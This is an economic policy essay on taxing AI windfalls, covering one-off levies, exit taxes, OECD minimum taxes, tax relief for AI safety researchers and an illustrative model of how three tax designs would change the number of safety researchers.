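In theory, a levy does the least harm when it is a complete surprise. *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) explains that people can't reduce what they owe if the government values their wealth on a date before they knew about the tax. Surprise is hard to achieve in a democracy. In Cyprus, bank deposits fell from about €80 billion in late 2012 to €70 billion in February 2013, after press reports that depositors might have to help pay for a bailout. The government announced its levy in March and shut the banks for 12 days, but parliament rejected the plan.

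Governments that can't impose a tax by surprise usually backdate it instead. California's Proposition 40 used an early residence date for this reason, and the California Budget Center expected a court challenge to it. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected tax on existing capital would do less damage than a continuing tax on normal returns. But they set it aside as impractical, because it looks like expropriation and a government may want to repeat it.

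Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) sets out conditions under which a levy should not reduce later saving and investment, even if the government can't promise never to repeat it. Everyone must know in advance which events would trigger the levy, outsiders must be able to check whether those events have happened, and the government must not control them.

The Windfall Clause's threshold, profit equal to 1% of the world's economic output, nearly meets these conditions because auditors can check it and no government could easily bring it about. A law that let ministers decide when AI profits had become excessive would not meet them. The proposed tax on AI tokens would meet them only partly, because its rates would rise with unemployment, which a government's own policies affect.

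Fixed rules protect new recruits well, but companies and founders also know the terms in advance and can plan to avoid them. A company approaching the threshold could delay profits, and a founder could move abroad before the company reaches it.

### Will a one-time levy stay one-time?

Taxes introduced as one-off or temporary have a mixed record of staying that way. Economics Observatory reports that Italy repeated its levy in 1937 to pay for weapons, and that Finland and the Netherlands each used capital levies twice in the 1940s. More recently, in May 2022, Britain announced a temporary 25% tax on oil and gas profits, on top of the existing 40%, to end in December 2025. KPMG later reported that the government had moved the end date to March 2029. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the tax will now end in March 2030 and a permanent replacement will follow.

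Ireland's experience was better. In 2011 it introduced a four-year levy on private pension funds, set at 0.6% of their assets a year. The government added a surcharge in 2014 and extended the levy for a year at a lower rate, which provoked complaints, but then let it end. The levy raised nearly €2.4 billion. Iceland also extended a temporary wealth tax, then dropped it soon after a backlash. O'Donovan suggests that voters can stop a government from repeating a levy, because they often dislike tax rises even on the rich.

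He also finds that after the world wars people generally believed governments when they said a levy wouldn't return, since the levies paid for something nobody wanted to happen again. An AI windfall is more like a jump in oil profits. Another generation of models could make another group of founders rich in 2030, and every argument for the first levy would apply to them. In the economic model in *A One-Off Wealth Levy*, the damage stays small because people believe the levy won't return, so the prospect of a second one is a serious weakness.

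A government could do several things to convince people that it won't repeat the levy. It could spend the money on a temporary expense, as Czechoslovakia did after the First World War when it used its levy to set up the new state. A fund that sends every American a yearly payment, as Senator Sanders proposes, would instead give the government a permanent reason to top it up. The government could also pair the levy with a constitutional ban on a second one. Voters will sometimes pass such bans, as they did with Proposition 42.

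A law is also more predictable than a private deal. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make this argument in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* for the equity levy, which they designed and Sanders adopted. They warn that if companies hand over shares voluntarily, this president or the next could undo the agreement without public input. But tax laws are easy to change too. Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while many other laws need more votes. Faivre and Cen see this as an advantage, but it would also make a second levy easier to impose.

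#### Paying in money or in shares

France's 1945 levy closely resembles an AI windfall tax because it taxed gains between two dates as well as total wealth. The top rates were 20% on wealth and 100% on wartime gains. Brassac (2026) estimates in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* that the bills came to 12% of a year's national income. But people paid over several years while prices rose by around 50% a year, so the payments were worth only about 3%. The tax office also missed much of the wartime profit. Gains on AI shares should be easier to trace, since companies record the date and price of every grant.

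For AI staff, a volatile share price is a bigger danger than inflation. Suppose a government had taxed each person's Anthropic shares at half their value and fixed the bill in dollars at the first day's closing price of $97.17. When the price fell to $73.85 the following week, the bill would have equalled two thirds of the holding's value. Letting staff pay in shares avoids this problem, and nobody has to sell during a lock-up. There is an American precedent for paying tax in something other than money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

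### Exit taxes

When people leave a country, an exit tax charges them on the rise in value of their assets, as if they had sold everything the day before. The United States already has one for rich people who give up their citizenship and for rich foreigners who leave after holding a green card (permanent residence) in at least eight of the previous 15 years.

A founder with a $1 billion gain on their shares would owe about $238 million in federal tax on leaving the country, the same as if they had stayed and sold. The exit tax therefore removes the incentive to leave to avoid tax on past gains, but it doesn't cover future gains. A founder who leaves when their company is worth $10 million pays almost no exit tax, even if the company later grows to $10 billion. Shares in a private company are also hard to value, so people who leave can argue for a low figure.

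Exit taxes suit founders better than researchers. A Canadian safety researcher with several million dollars of shares and seven years on a green card has a good reason to go home before the eighth year, when the tax can start to apply. A recruit who has heard about this rule may never apply for a green card. Restricting the tax to gains above $100 million would spare nearly all researchers. People who can't sell their shares should also be able to pay later, because otherwise the tax could stop someone from leaving the country for reasons of conscience.

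### Agreements between countries

The best precedent for coordination is the minimum tax on company profits negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It sets a 15% floor for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million a year. If a company pays only 5% in one country, other countries can collect the other 10 percentage points, so the company gains much less by moving profits there. More than 140 countries committed to the wider reform, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

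The largest gap for AI is that the minimum tax will go ahead without covering American multinationals, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Even if it covered them, a country charging the 15% minimum could undercut one that taxed AI windfalls at 50% by 35 points. It could also hand the 15% back to companies as grants. Windfall Trust proposes raising the minimum for the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%, but accepts that companies might split themselves up to avoid it.

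A second part of the OECD plan would do more to keep researchers where they are. Countries could tax a quarter of a company's profits above 10% of revenue, divided among them according to where its customers are. If a laboratory had profits of $30 billion on revenue of $100 billion, $20 billion would be above the threshold, and countries could tax a quarter of that, or $5 billion. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $500 million of that wherever the company did its research, so the laboratory could not reduce this tax by moving its staff. The United States has objected, and this part has stalled.

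The OECD minimum tax applies to companies, not to personal income. Countries still compete openly for skilled people through income tax, as Denmark did with its flat rate for foreigners. An agreement between the few countries with leading AI laboratories could limit the tax breaks they offer AI staff, but governments that see AI as a race have little reason to sign one.

### Relief for safety work

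If a tax did drive safety researchers away, a government could compensate them or pay for more of their work. But subsidies for particular professions can encourage people to relabel what they do. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Benjamin Lockwood gives the example of financial consultants, who would say they were "educating their clients" to qualify for a teachers' subsidy. Industries would also lobby for better rates. He prefers public grants for medical research and higher public salaries for good teachers.

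#### Tax credits and the definition of safety

Suppose an AI laboratory spends $100 million of its $1 billion payroll on safety work, and the government offers a 30% tax credit on safety pay. The credit is worth $30 million. If the company then counts reliability testing, content filters and half of its customer support tools as safety, the safety share of its payroll rises from 10% to 40%, and the government pays $120 million instead of $30 million for the same research.

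A tighter definition would help. For instance, the credit could cover only tests for dangerous abilities whose results go to a public body. But a fixed list soon goes out of date, and it would leave out unusual ideas that may turn out to be important. Relief for anyone who does AI safety research at a university, non-profit or public institute would be harder to abuse, because it is much easier to check who employs people than what they work on. However, it would miss the laboratory staff who work with unreleased models.

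#### Public salaries and fellowships

Governments struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists, and Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI industry could provide a steady source of money for oversight. Revenue from a profits tax would be less steady than they hope. If profits halved, so would the salary budget. Safety institutes would also have a reason to want AI companies to do well, because their funding would depend on those profits. Holding several years of salaries in reserve would reduce both problems. Ministers could also cut the budgets of public researchers who publish something embarrassing.

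Fellowships pay people to enter the field. Their real cost depends on how many recipients would have come anyway:

cost per extra researcher = cost per recipient / share who would not otherwise do the work

In a hypothetical example, a $50,000 tax credit for each of 1,000 existing safety researchers costs $50 million. If it persuades 20 of them to stay, that is $2.5 million for each one kept. If a fellowship costs $150,000 and half of the fellows would otherwise have done something else, each extra researcher costs $300,000. A new fellow can't replace someone with ten years of experience, but tax relief for people already in the job will usually go mostly to those who would have stayed anyway.

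#### Donations

Keeping donations deductible protects the money that AI staff give to outside research, but it leaves the government with less revenue to spend as it chooses.

The main abuse of the charitable deduction is delay. Americans can claim it as soon as they put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving, even if no charity receives anything for decades. A deadline for paying out the money would make the tax relief more useful for safety research, which may matter most in the next few years.

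#### Is it fair?

If doing good for others justifies a tax break, many people with lower salaries than AI safety researchers have at least as strong a claim to one. A nurse who earns $80,000 would be right to ask why a researcher on $2 million should get a tax break, and a teacher could ask the same. Lockwood cites an estimate that replacing one of the worst teachers with an average one for a year raises the class's lifetime earnings by about $250,000, far more than the teacher is paid.

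The objection is persuasive against special tax rates for laboratory staff. It is weaker against public salaries and grants, because these pay for a particular job, usually much less than a laboratory offers, and taxpayers can see the cost in the budget.

### An illustration with 1,000 researchers

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It estimates how much safety work, in full-time researchers, each of three policies would add or remove under these assumptions.

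- **Starting point.** American laboratories employ 1,000 safety researchers, 300 of them from abroad. Each earns $2 million a year, mostly in stock, and keeps 47 cents of each extra dollar.
- **Effort and migration.** The elasticity of effort is 0.05 for people who work mostly for the purpose, or 1.09, as for American inventors in companies. The elasticity for foreign researchers' location is 0.5 or 1. Nobody else moves.
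- **Income tax.** The top rate rises by ten points nationally and applies to all of their pay.
- **Equity levy.** The government takes half of each company once, and the laboratories restore the value of old unvested grants. Staff see either no chance or a 20% chance of a second levy before their next grants vest, while investors expect none. Up to 20 researchers put off retirement because they are less rich.
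- **Profit tax.** It leaves pay unchanged and provides $250 million a year for 500 safety posts outside the laboratories. Between 10% and 50% of the posts go to people who would otherwise not do safety work. Laboratories cut their own safety teams by up to 5% in response.

| Policy | What changes | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Foreign researchers leave | −34 | −64 |
| | The rest do less | −11 | −215 |
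| | **Total** | **−45** | **−279** |
| Equity levy | Some retire later | +20 | 0 |
| | Foreign researchers leave | 0 | −30 |
| | The rest do less | 0 | −105 |
| | **Total** | **+20** | **−135** |
| Profit tax | New people fill public posts | +250 | +50 |
| | Laboratories cut safety teams | 0 | −50 |
| | **Total** | **+250** | **0** |

The income tax result depends mainly on how strongly effort responds to the tax. Changing only the migration response from weak to strong raises the loss from 45 to 75 researchers, while changing only the effort response raises it to 256. The strong effort response is probably too high for safety researchers. With an effort elasticity of 0.25 and weak migration, the loss is about 90.

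The equity levy's effect on safety work depends mostly on whether researchers fear a second levy. If nobody expects one, the first levy doesn't reduce safety work, however strongly researchers respond to tax. With a 20% chance of another levy, the loss is 21 researchers if they respond weakly to tax and 135 if they respond strongly, before counting later retirements.

The profit tax does best largely because it pays for 500 posts, but the other two taxes could pay for them too. The income tax would then lead to anything from a gain of 205 researchers to a loss of 229, and the equity levy to anything from a gain of 270 to a loss of 85. The profit tax would still have the mildest worst case. The table also counts a year of work outside a laboratory as equal to a year inside. If outside researchers can't study unreleased models and achieve only half as much, the posts add the equivalent of 25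 to 125 researchers.

Exempting the 1,000 safety researchers from the income tax rise would cost the government up to $200 million a year. That is $4.4 million for each researcher's worth of work kept if researchers respond weakly to the tax, and about $700,000 if they respond strongly. Public posts cost between $1 million and $5 million for each extra researcher, so neither option is clearly cheaper. But if the laboratories persuaded the tax office that another 1,000 equally well-paid employees also did safety work, the exemption would cost twice as much without keeping any more safety research.
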